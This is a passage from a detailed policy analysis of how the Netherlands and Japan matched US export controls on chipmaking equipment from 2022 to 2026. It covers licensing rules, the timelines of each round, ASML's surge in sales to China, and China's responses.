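The deposition entries are also relevant to the promise not to backfill. Although Japan's list has 11 entries and the American rule has 11 types of deposition tool, one Japanese entry alone covers at least 95% of the American list, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft. The other ten entries cover tools that were not on the American list and that the United States restricted only through its end-use control.

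The entry for immersion machines uses the same formula as the Dutch order, with K at 0.25 and a limit of 45 nm. It had no overlay limit in 2023, but METI added one of 2.4 nm the following year, as its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) shows. Until then, the Japanese control was wider than the Dutch one. Nikon would have needed a licence for an immersion machine with an overlay of 2.0 nm, while ASML would not. This probably made little practical difference because Nikon sold few immersion machines.

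### Simpler licences for 42 destinations

The Japanese controls apply to every country, but licensing is easier for some destinations. Exporters to 42 countries and territories can use a "bulk licence", which covers many shipments, so they do not have to apply for each one. According to CISTEC, this group consists of the 42 Wassenaar members except Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore.

Nakagawa and colleagues describe three relevant kinds of bulk licence. A general bulk licence is available only for exports to the most trusted countries, such as the United States. A special general bulk licence covers some additional destinations, but the exporter must have a compliance programme. The only bulk licence available for China is a specific bulk licence, which covers repeated sales to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship. Without it, the exporter must apply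 for each shipment separately. METI grants no bulk licences for the group of countries that includes North Korea.

Companies can export to trusted partners such as Taiwan and South Korea under a bulk licence, so the new control need not delay those orders. METI can still make a company account for how it uses the licence. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* was therefore not quite right to report that trusted partners could go on importing without a licence.

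About 160 countries fall outside the group of 42. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said on 31 March that exports to these countries, including China, would need individual licences. He added that this was not an embargo and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use.

### Country-neutral on paper

Unlike the American rule of October 2022, which names China, the Dutch and Japanese rules do not single it out. The Dutch government called its order "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Nishimura denied that Japan was following the United States.

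There is good evidence that the governments still coordinated. Nishimura himself acknowledged exchanging views with the American and Dutch governments. The Dutch and Japanese texts also share several technical details. Both use the same K and the same 45 nm limit for lithography, and both have an entry for plasma deposition of an insulating layer with a dielectric constant below 3.3 in gaps less than 25 nm wide. The two ministries are unlikely to have arrived at these numbers independently. The deposition entries do differ on the depth of the gap, which must be more than 50 nm in the Japanese text and at least equal to the gap's width in the Dutch one.

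Because the wording is neutral, exporters also need licences for sales that raise no concerns. The Japanese government reduced this burden through bulk licences, and the Dutch order exempts shipments within the EU. The neutral wording let both governments deny that they were targeting China. It also made it easier to propose the same controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding document rules out measures directed against any state or group of states.

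How strictly a country-neutral rule treats China depends on licensing decisions, most of which are not public. Van Gerven wrote in 2023 that people expected the Dutch government to refuse licences for Chinese customers. Reuters reported in July 2023, as cited by CSIS, that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

### Where the allied rules were narrower

The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled lists of machines. The American rule also controlled what a machine was for and what American citizens could do. In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that the allied controls would have three gaps as a result. CSIS quotes this testimony, and the texts published later bear it out:

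- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced fabs in China without a licence, unlike Americans.
- Neither country had anything like the Entity List for Chinese chip companies. Japan does have an end-user list, but only for organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
- Neither country matched the American control on supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment.

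Wolf concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China things that their American competitors could not. For example, a Chinese fab that makes 14 nm chips might want an ordinary etching tool that fabs also use for older chips. Lam Research would need an American licence because of what the fab makes, and would face a presumption of denial. Tokyo Electron would need a Japanese licence only if the tool itself met a specification on the Japanese list. The two governments had therefore closed most of the gap for the specialised tools on the American list, but left much of it open for general-purpose tools.

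The Dutch and Japanese rules also have less reach abroad than the American ones. Japan does not generally control the re-export of a machine that left the country with a METI licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. Neither country has a counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule, so a company might avoid the controls by moving production abroad. CSIS cites a precedent from 2019, when Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. Production of an immersion machine, with its thousands of specialised parts, would be much harder to move, but production of simpler equipment could be easier.

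The Dutch order covers complete machines, specially designed parts and accessories, and the technology needed to develop, make or use the listed equipment. This supports CSIS's inference in March that the understanding covered components. CSIS had also expected milder treatment for foreign-owned fabs in China. Neither country's rules distinguish between fabs by owner, so any such treatment would have to come through licensing decisions.

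### Which steps took longest

The table counts days from the American rule of 7 October 2022. For Japan, the draft of 31 March serves as the public announcement.

| Step | Netherlands | Days since previous step | Japan | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political understanding | Day 112 (27 January) | 112 | Day 112 (27 January) | 112 |
| Public announcement | Day 152 (8 March) | 40 | Day 175 (31 March) | 63 |
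| Publication of the legal text | Day 266 (30 June) | 114 | Day 228 (23 May) | 53 |
| Entry into force | Day 329 (1 September) | 63 | Day 289 (23 July) | 61 |

The longest step after the understanding was the 114 days between the Dutch letter and the order. Each of the three steps in Japan took about two months.

The comparison makes both allies look somewhat slow because it includes the time Dutch and Japanese officials spent writing their rules, but starts only when the United States published its finished rule, after months of drafting.

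The notice periods before entry into force would have been the easiest to shorten. The United States had set none for its equipment controls. The Dutch government observed a customary minimum period between publication and entry into force, but this was not an absolute requirement. Its 2024 extension of the controls took effect the day after publication, according to the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). If the government had done the same in 2023, the order would have bound exporters from 1 July, day 267. However, the extension was a smaller change for companies that already knew the procedure.

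METI could have saved up to 60 days in the same way, which would have brought its controls into force on day 229, but it is less clear that it would have been willing to. When it amended the ordinance in 2024, it again left two months between promulgation and entry into force. The public comment period took about another month, so consultation and notice together made up roughly half of the 177 days Japan needed after the understanding.

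It is harder to say how much of the Dutch 114 days was avoidable. Drafting alone does not seem to explain the delay, because METI had a complete draft of 23 items 63 days after the understanding, while the Dutch government took 154 days to publish a much shorter list. Dutch officials were also consulting companies and seeking support in the EU, and they may have been settling thresholds with the Americans and the Japanese. The Dutch government could legally have acted without European support, but it would have faced any Chinese retaliation with less backing from its neighbours.

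Schreinemacher defended the notice period as giving companies "the time they need to adapt". It also gave Chinese customers more time to take delivery of machines before the licence requirement took effect. Even after 1 September, ASML could continue some deliveries under transitional licences.

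## What China did before the controls took effect

Chinese customers bought machines worth about €6.4 billion from ASML in 2023, nearly three times as much as in 2022. The Dutch government announced its controls on 8 March, and more than 90% of the year's sales to China came after the first quarter. The controls took effect on 1 September, but transitional licences let ASML deliver some restricted machines until 31 December, 298 days after the announcement.

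### ASML's sales to China

China accounted for 29% of ASML's net system sales in 2023 (ASML, 2025), or about €6.4 billion. These sales include only machines. China's share of total net sales, which also include €5.6 billion for servicing and upgrades, was 26.3% (ASML, *Annual Report 2023*), or about €7.2 billion.

The reported 46% for the third quarter of 2023 is also a share of ASML's system sales, although TrendForce, a market research firm, calls it a share of total revenue. Machines for China made up about 37% of ASML's total revenue that quarter.

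The table uses system sales. The totals come from ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024) and its other results. For most quarters, China's shares come from press reports on those results: Pan (2022), in *Tech war*, DIGITIMES, TrendForce, the South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast* (2024) and TechNode's *China accounts for nearly half of ASML's Q2 revenue* (2024). The entry for the second half of 2022 is the €2.16 billion that Asia Financial reports for the full year, minus the first-half figure.

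| Period | System sales, all countries | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | €2.3 billion | 34% | €0.8 billion |
| Q2 2022 | €4.1 billion | 10% | €0.4 billion |
| Q3 and Q4 2022 | €9.0 billion | about 11% | €1.0 billion |
| Q1 2023 | €5.3 billion | 8% | €0.4 billion |
| Q2 2023 | €5.6 billion | 24% | €1.3 billion |
| Q3 2023 | €5.3 billion | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| Q4 2023 | €5.7 billion | 39% | €2.2 billion |
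| Q1 2024 | €4.0 billion | 49% | €1.9 billion |
| Q2 2024 | €4.8 billion | 49% | €2.3 billion |
| Q3 2024 | €5.9 billion | 47% | €2.8 billion |
| Q4 2024 | €7.1 billion | 27% | €1.9 billion |

China's 46% share was the peak for 2023 only. Its share was higher in the first three quarters of 2024, and its purchases in euros were highest in the third quarter, well after the transitional licences had ended.

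China's share in a single quarter can be misleading. It fell from 34% to 10% in early 2022 mainly because ASML delivered many EUV machines to other markets, Pan reports. China cannot buy EUV machines, so every EUV delivery lowers its share even if its own purchases stay the same.

The sales figures can also lag behind deliveries. ASML (2022) describes "fast shipments", in which the company skips some factory tests and completes them at the customer's site. It books the revenue only after the customer formally accepts the machine, so some machines that reached China in late 2023 may appear in the 2024 figures.

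In December 2023, the last month of the transitional licences, China imported $1.1 billion worth of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, according to customs data reported by Bloomberg. That was almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, so the figure for December 2022 must have been only about $100 million.

There is less evidence for Japan. METI's controls affected about 10 Japanese companies, according to Nordot, a Japanese news platform. The trade minister expected little harm to them because the rules covered only "extremely advanced" technology. Bloomberg reported that Tokyo Electron's revenue share from China fell in its last fiscal year, but that year ended in March 2023, just as METI published its draft, so the fall does not reflect what Chinese customers did during the notice period.

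CSIS found that Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, both did better in China than elsewhere from 2016 to 2024. Early buying could explain this, but so could China's large programme of factory construction. Customers of Japanese companies also had less time to stock up, because the controls took effect 114 days after METI's draft.

### The confidential stopgap

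American officials had foreseen that ASML might sell heavily to China before the Dutch controls began. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that the American and Dutch governments had secretly agreed in 2023 to prevent this. Under the agreement, ASML was to give customers outside China priority for shipments of immersion machines until the controls took effect.

The agreement failed because giving other customers priority limits sales to China only while those customers want the machines. In 2023 the chip industry was in a downturn and many of them did not want more machines, so ASML turned to its Chinese customers and successfully lobbied the Dutch government for export licences. The people who described the agreement to Bloomberg said ASML had not violated the letter of the agreement.

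The Dutch government also had little legal power over these sales for most of the year, because ASML did not need a Dutch licence to ship an immersion machine to China until 1 September. Before then, the agreement depended on the company's cooperation. After that date the government could have refused, but it granted licences. A cap on the number of machines for China would have been harder to comply with formally while sales rose, though no public record shows whether the Americans asked for one.

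All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Dutch trade ministry would not discuss specific cases, and the US National Security Council declined to comment. ASML's figures at least confirm the outcome, with sales to China rising almost sixfold between the first and third quarters of 2023.

In October 2023 the United States announced its own limits on foreign companies' exports of immersion machines, and late in the year it asked ASML to halt some scheduled shipments immediately. Some Dutch officials accused the Americans of bullying the country's largest company, but the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, said in November that the Dutch government should have limited the exports sooner.

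### The licences that ran to the end of 2023

ASML held licences to ship three of its most advanced DUV models to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *ASML restricted from shipping some chip-making gear to China* (2024). On 1 January 2024, day 451, it announced that the Dutch government had "recently" partly revoked a licence for two of them, the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), this affected "a small number of customers in China" and was not expected to have a material effect on the company's outlook for 2023. The machines cost €80–90 million each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which also cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government acted under American pressure.

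The revocation stopped only the last few deliveries, because the licence covered shipments in 2023 and had little time left to run. It matters more as evidence that the Dutch government could withdraw a licence at short notice, and could presumably have done so in September.

Dutch law required ASML to have an export licence from 1 September 2023, but little changed until the new year for Chinese chipmakers whose orders were covered by transitional licences. Press reports often date the Dutch controls from January 2024. The six-point clock therefore ends on 31 December 2023, day 450, when the last transitional licence ended. That was 338 days after the political understanding, about three times as long as the diplomacy had taken.

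### Why sales rose so much

CSIS thinks Chinese companies most likely bought early because they expected further controls. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, called it a "buying spree" before "the drawbridge gets pulled up". Statements from equipment makers directly support this explanation. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM both said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought, and the following month a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking". CSIS concludes that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed.

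ASML explains the surge differently. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, wrote in the annual report that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When other customers postponed their orders in 2023, ASML could fill the Chinese ones. The Chinese customers' factories were ready, while some elsewhere were not. TrendForce reported in October 2023 that Wennink quoted these customers as saying, "We are happy to take the machines that others don't want."

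ASML's figures allow a rough test of this account. Its total system sales were almost the same in the first and third quarters of 2023, but their make-up changed a lot. EUV machines made up 54% of the total in the first quarter, by DIGITIMES' figures, and 35% in the third, according to TrendForce:

| System sales | Q1 2023 | Q3 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (none for China) | €2.9 billion | €1.9 billion |
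| Other machines, outside China | €2.0 billion | €1.0 billion |
| Other machines, China | €0.4 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Total | €5.3 billion | €5.3 billion |

ASML's sales to China rose by €2 billion between the two quarters, while its sales of comparable machines elsewhere fell by €1 billion. Machines that other customers did not take could therefore account for about half of the increase. The rest came from additional sales of non-EUV machines. This estimate compares only two quarters, and ASML does not publish how many machines of each model go to each country.

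Weak demand elsewhere explains why ASML had machines to sell, but not why Chinese companies wanted so many. The two explanations for that demand, backlog and stockpiling, overlap. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, attributed the strong sales of 2023 to orders from the end of 2022, according to TrendForce. The United States had issued its rule that October, so a Chinese chipmaker that ordered a machine in November may have been stockpiling, even though ASML later counted the machine as part of its backlog.

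Some of the demand certainly came earlier. Pan reported that in July 2022, before the American rule, Wennink described strong Chinese demand for both immersion and dry machines. But American officials were already pressing for a ban on immersion machines, so even those customers had some reason to hurry.

American suppliers, whose controls came without a notice period, offer a rough comparison. China's share of revenue at Applied Materials fell for a second year in fiscal 2023, to 27%, and at Lam Research it fell to about a quarter from a peak of over 35%, according to Bloomberg. These companies lost Chinese business while ASML was gaining it. The difference may be partly because the American rule took effect immediately, but ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, and the financial years do not match exactly. CSIS's data are also hard to reconcile with the falling shares, since they show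 that Chinese revenue at the three largest American equipment makers grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

The surge continued into 2024, when the Dutch controls were fully in effect. Chinese companies still had reason to stockpile whatever was legal, because the Dutch controls covered only the newest immersion machines and the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its own controls every year. In October 2024 ASML told Cheng (2024) that it expected China's share to return to a more normal level as it worked through unmet Chinese demand and other markets recovered.

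China's share of ASML's sales did fall. A year later, ASML expected China to provide just over 25% of its total sales in 2025 (China Daily, *China crucial to ASML's global growth, executive says*, 2025) and forecast a significant drop in its China sales in 2026 (Caixin, *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End*, 2025). The decline doesn't show whether China had been stockpiling or ASML had been filling a backlog of orders, because sales would fall once either was complete.

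Stockpiling probably accounts for a good part of the surge, particularly the December 2023 jump in imports, which is hard to explain without the approaching deadline. But the downturn and the unfilled orders would have raised ASML's sales to China that year even if no government had announced controls.

### China's retaliation

Before Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, China announced that from August it would restrict exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Nordot described the measure as apparent retaliation for the American controls and reported that Japan's rules had also triggered a backlash from China.

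The restrictions came too late to slow the first round of controls, because both allies had already published their rules, which took effect on the planned dates. They also did not deter the Dutch government from extending its controls in 2024.

The fear of retaliation probably had more influence than the retaliation itself. It was the main reason for the secrecy in January, and it gave Dutch officials a reason to seek European support before they issued their order. If seeking that support took even a few weeks, it caused more delay than the metal restrictions did. Fear of China may also have made the allied rules narrower than the American rule, but the governments had legal and commercial reasons for that too.

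### What the equipment controls have achieved

The allied governments wanted to keep advanced equipment out of China while allowing trade in equipment for older chips, so high sales to China do not by themselves mean that the controls failed. CSIS concludes that the controls mostly changed what China buys, with China buying fewer advanced tools than it would otherwise have bought and more tools for older chips. Other countries bought the advanced machines instead. Wennink told Bloomberg in January 2024 that 90% of ASML's business in China involved mature technology.

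The most prominent evidence against the controls is a 7 nm chip that SMIC made for a Huawei smartphone, but it is weak evidence of how much the delay in 2023 helped China. The chip raised fears in Washington that the controls had come too late, and Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that SMIC had used ASML's machines to make it. SMIC probably bought those machines before the surge, because a chip takes months to make and SMIC first had to install the machines and develop the process. A Dutch order in January 2023 would not have taken away machines that SMIC already had.

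China's progress in making its own equipment has been slower than its government planned. An official roadmap of 2015 set these targets, which CSIS reproduces:

- half of the equipment for 90–32 nm chips to come from Chinese makers before 2020
- 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips before 2025
- a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025
- a Chinese EUV machine before 2030

Chinese makers' overall share was still only 10–15% in 2023, almost all of it for older chips. In September 2024, Bernstein judged that China would probably beat the chip design and manufacturing goals it set in 2015 but might miss its equipment goals.

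It is harder to say whether the controls caused this. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly in the later years. CSIS suggests that growth slowed either because the controls made it harder to get foreign parts and expertise, or because Chinese fabs bought so much foreign equipment that they temporarily needed less from domestic suppliers. If the second explanation is right, the stockpile helped Chinese chipmakers but temporarily held back the country's equipment industry. The data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and the lithography company SMEE, so they could miss some of the most important work.

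The controls have had drawbacks for the countries that adopted them. In 2021, the three big American equipment makers' sales to China were 1.6 times as large as all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, so most of the machines came from factories abroad, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that companies originally supplied China from abroad largely to avoid controls that applied only to exports from American soil. More recently, Chinese customers have begun requiring suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

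ASML's sales to China came to €6.0 billion over the last three quarters of 2023, compared with about €1.6 billion if they had stayed at their 2022 average. The difference of €4.4 billion is a high estimate of what Chinese chipmakers gained from the delay, because it includes old orders and many machines that the Dutch order never restricted.

Wennink's 90% figure leads to a much lower estimate. The other 10% of ASML's 2023 system sales to China would be about €640 million, enough for seven or eight machines at €80–90 million each. The true number could well be higher, because a fab that makes mature chips can also order an advanced immersion machine and later use it for something else.

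Those who think the delay defeated much of the purpose can point out that such machines stay useful for years, so a few months of extra deliveries can support advanced production long after the controls begin. CSIS also thinks Chinese companies are probably using unrestricted tools, which work for both old and new chips, in their advanced fabs. If so, a stockpile of ordinary equipment could be more valuable than one would expect from its specifications.

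The controls probably still limit China. It had no EUV machines to stockpile, and multiple patterning on immersion machines is a poorer substitute. Huawei's small estimated output of AI chips in 2025 also suggests this, though the equipment controls only partly explain the low output.

The delay seems to have weakened the controls without defeating them. Chinese chipmakers gained a larger stock of machines, but not a lasting source of new ones at the most advanced level. How much they can produce with these machines depends partly on spare parts and maintenance from the original suppliers, which later became a separate dispute between the United States and its allies.

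## How later rounds of controls were coordinated

The United States widened its equipment controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan each took almost eleven months to follow the 2023 update, so they were no faster than in the first round. They followed the 2024 update much sooner, the Netherlands within four months and Japan within six.

The numbers in brackets are days since the American rule.

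| | First round | 2023 update | 2024 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule | 7 October 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 2 December 2024 |
| Main Dutch additions | Newer immersion machines, some deposition tools | Older immersion machines | Inspection, metrology, deposition and cleaning tools; lithography software |
| Main Japanese additions | 23 types of equipment | Revised limits for those types; electron microscopes; quantum computers | Inspection, etching, deposition and annealing tools; masks; design software; advanced chips |
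| Dutch text published | 30 June 2023 (266) | 6 September 2024 (325) | 15 January 2025 (44) |
| Dutch entry into force | 1 September 2023 (329) | 7 September 2024 (326) | 1 April 2025 (120) |
| Japanese text published | 23 May 2023 (228) | 8 July 2024 (265) | 3 April 2025 (122) |
| Japanese entry into force | 23 July 2023 (289) | 8 September 2024 (327) | 28 May 2025 (177) |

### The older immersion machines

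The overlay limit in the 2023 Dutch order let ASML sell two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to China without a Dutch licence. These are roughly in the middle of its product range, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a copy of a Reuters report.

On 17 October 2023 the United States restricted these machines itself. It raised the overlay limit in its control to 2.40 nm and set the de minimis threshold for the machines at zero, so a single controlled American part brings a machine under US export rules. The usual 25% threshold had prevented the Trump administration from using those rules against the EUV sale.

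The American requirement applied to machines bound for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list, so the Dutch government could take over the licensing at any time by listing them.

Until 7 September 2024, ASML needed a licence from the US government to ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese fab, while the Dutch government licensed the NXT:2000i and later models. On that date, the Dutch government extended its own control to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the American exception for equipment that the exporting country controls itself, and confirms that the company would now apply to the Dutch government for both older models. ASML called this a "technical change"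 and expected no effect on its financial outlook.

Chinese fabs therefore could not freely buy these machines for advanced chips during the 326 days between the American update and the Dutch control. American officials kept deciding on Dutch exports in that period, whereas ASML had been able to keep shipping during the Dutch delay in the first round. The Dutch government had less security reason to hurry this time, but it did have an interest in regaining its authority. Reuters expected the change to relieve some of the tension between the two governments.

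According to the explanatory note to the order, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the government gave one day's notice to spare the industry significant disadvantages. Companies normally want more time, but here a longer notice period would have kept ASML under American licensing.

The Dutch control is formally wider than the American one it replaced, because it covers every customer outside the EU rather than only advanced Chinese fabs. Officials expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. The control also affects machines ASML had already sold. A few days after the order, the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that spare parts and software updates for the two models would need a licence too, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

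### Japan's 2024 amendment

Japan's list began covering comparable Nikon machines in July 2023, 86 days before the American update, and at first had no overlay limit. METI's 2024 amendment narrowed the control slightly by adding a limit of 2.4 nm, and the Dutch government widened its own control to the same limit.

METI revised the limits for the 23 types of equipment to secure a "level playing field", according to its outline as reproduced by CISTEC. The ministry had considered recent export controls in other countries, though it did not name the American update. It partly aimed to keep Japanese companies from losing sales to foreign competitors.

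The revised limits took effect in Japan on 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch extension. METI had set this date in July. The Dutch government gave only one day's notice of its order, so it could have chosen almost any date. The two governments may well have arranged the timing together.

The amendment also added items largely unrelated to the October 2023 update, such as quantum computers, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips. The United States controlled similar items only in September 2024, two months after METI published its text, with an exception for states that had equivalent controls. The Dutch government followed on 18 October with a separate order, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024). It took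 effect on 1 December, according to Global Trade Alert. The three governments acted on these technologies within about five months of one another.

### The December 2024 update

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three software items to its control list, according to Asia Business Daily. The Dutch government published its response 44 days later, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). The order adds 12 equipment entries:

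- seven for deposition tools
- two for cleaning tools
- one for systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers
- one for systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- one for equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1%

The last entry concerns upgrades. For example, ASML needs a licence to supply equipment that would raise the output of a fab's immersion machine from 200 wafers an hour to 202. Otherwise, a Chinese fab could expand production without buying another machine. The order also covers software that optimises the mask patterns for DUV lithography.

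The inspection entry extends to equipment well behind the most advanced. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, notes that the most advanced chipmakers now look for defects smaller than 10 nm. In *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025), the Dutch government nonetheless described the extension as covering "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". It promised to judge licence applications case by case.

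Exporters had 76 days to prepare before the control took effect on 1 April. According to the explanatory note, the timing was based on the industry's needs, but a similar reason was given for a single day's notice four months earlier. The longer notice makes sense because most of the new items had not needed a licence before, so companies had to set up new procedures.

Japan published a draft ordinance on 31 January 2025 and took comments until 1 March, according to CISTEC. METI issued the ordinance on 3 April, and it took effect on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025) mentions testing equipment, photomasks, annealing machines and tools that reduce errors in lithography. Press reports counted 21 new items, but Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, could not match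 that number to the final text.

Hamamoto works for a company that sells export-compliance software and has corrected several errors in earlier editions of the article, but its summary of the ordinance is useful for comparison with the Dutch order. Both governments control inspection systems for wafers of at least 300 mm that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, as well as mask-optimisation software for DUV lithography. As in 2023, the shared details are good evidence that officials worked from a common list.

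The Japanese package was not solely a response to the American update. According to METI's April 2025 outline, some changes reflect agreements in Wassenaar and similar bodies. The package also included Japan's annual revision of its control list, so the ministry may have timed the equipment controls to fit that schedule.

### Where Japan saved time

The Japanese process has a fairly constant part and a variable one:

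| US rule | Days from US rule to Japanese draft | Days from draft to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 175 | 114 |
| October 2023 | 192 | 135 |
| December 2024 | 60 | 117 |

The draft date for the middle row is 26 April 2024, the day the Japanese press reported METI's plans, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amid Japan's Moves to Strengthen Semiconductor Export Controls*. That article mentions four new items but not the revised equipment limits, so METI may have proposed those limits separately.

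Once METI has a draft, it needs about four months for comments, revisions and notice to exporters. Nearly all the time saved in the latest round was saved before the draft was ready. Even if officials had a complete draft on the day of the American rule, Japan could not act in much less than four months without shortening its consultation or notice period. For a list revision published in November 2025, METI instead lengthened the notice period from the usual two months to three, which CISTEC attributes to the New Year holidays.

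The Dutch government has no comparable minimum notice period. It gave 63 days', one day's and 76 days' notice of its controls, so a Dutch control can take effect almost as soon as the minister decides to publish it.

### Why the allies were faster after December 2024

The most likely reason is that the governments had done more of the work before the United States issued its rule. In September 2024, when the Dutch government extended its control to the older immersion machines, Reuters reported that it was already discussing export policy with the United States. The December rule then exempted countries with their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, which implies that American officials expected them to act.

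The Dutch control took 207 days and the Japanese one 264 if the count starts on 6 September 2024, when the talks were certainly under way. The allies look slower on this measure, but American officials had also pressed both governments before the October 2022 rule, so an earlier starting point would lengthen the first round too. Coordination probably did get faster, but by less than the drop from 329 days to 120 suggests.

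By then officials also had a procedure they could reuse. The Dutch minister only had to replace the annex to an existing order, and METI amended the same ordinance as in 2023. The reference number of the January 2025 Dutch order appears to date from 2024. If so, the ministry opened the file less than a month after the American rule, or even before it.

The change of president in Washington may have added some urgency. The Biden administration issued the December rule seven weeks before it left office, and the Dutch government published its order five days before Donald Trump's inauguration, so both acted before a new administration could reopen the terms. This is a guess based on the dates, and it would not explain why Japan, which published its draft 11 days after the inauguration, was also much faster than before.

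### Elections, companies and fear of China

Dutch politics is an obvious explanation for the slow response to the October 2023 update. Rutte's cabinet collapsed in July 2023, and a caretaker government ran the country until July 2024. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, signed the extension two months after taking office.

However, the caretaker government was able to take contested decisions on exports to China, as it had partly revoked ASML's licence at the end of 2023. Japan had no change of government in those months and took one day longer than the Netherlands. Japan's governing coalition lost its majority in the October 2024 election, but METI still produced its next draft within 60 days of the American rule. Elections may have delayed individual decisions, but they do not explain the overall pattern.

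Companies clearly had some influence on the details. According to both Dutch explanatory notes, the government involved the industry in preparing the changes, and the notice periods suited the companies each time. It is less clear that lobbying slowed the later rounds. ASML had little reason to oppose the 2024 extension, which let it deal with one licensing authority again. The inspection and deposition controls of 2025 restricted more products, but the Dutch government adopted them faster.

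China objected every time. Its commerce ministry expressed "serious concerns" about the Japanese plans in April 2024. In September it accused the United States of coercing other countries, the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips reported after the extension. On the day METI published its 2025 ordinance, the Chinese ministry threatened "necessary measures". Japan and the Netherlands still went ahead on their planned dates.

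Fear of retaliation seems to have affected how the Dutch government acted more than whether it acted. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, reports that Dutch officials worried about being the only EU country openly restricting trade with China and pressed for a European approach. The EU partly adopted one in November 2025, when it added the Dutch entries from 2023 to its common list. According to the annex to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the older immersion machines and the tools added in 2025 stayed on the national list, so the Netherlands still bears sole responsibility for these later controls.

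The governments also differ on what the controls are for. The American aim, as quoted by Rogowsky, is to "maintain as large a lead as possible" in advanced chips and AI. In January 2025, Klever described a more limited Dutch aim, to "maintain control over who gains possession of what technology". The American aim is a reason to refuse most Chinese licence applications and to control more equipment as technology advances, while the Dutch aim allows a government to require licences for the same equipment and still grant them. These differences probably affect licensing decisions more than the speed of new rules, since the three governments ended up with many of the same technical limits.

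### No new equipment controls in 2026

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have added chipmaking equipment to its control list between May 2025 and November 2026. Japan changed other entries on 14 February 2026, adding peptide synthesisers, certain metal powders and modules that contain reprogrammable chips, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025). A Dutch decision of March 2026 adjusted the rules for general licences, partly to stop exporters from evading sanctions on Russia through Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, according to the Staatscourant (2026).

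This does not necessarily mean coordination had broken down. The 2025 American measures that Rogowsky describes cover chips, chip design software and companies owned by organisations on the Entity List. None is a new list of chipmaking tools, so the allies had nothing comparable to match that year.

American policy became harder for allies to follow in 2025. That spring the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July the administration dropped licence requirements for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

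Selling chips while restricting tools can be consistent, because a Chinese company that buys an American chip may remain dependent on the supplier, while one that obtains a lithography machine can make chips for years. But a Dutch minister would still have to explain why ASML should lose business in China while Nvidia gains some and the US government takes a share. The software decision also showed that the United States would trade away a control for something else it wanted, and an ally that had adopted a matching control would have angered China without any benefit.

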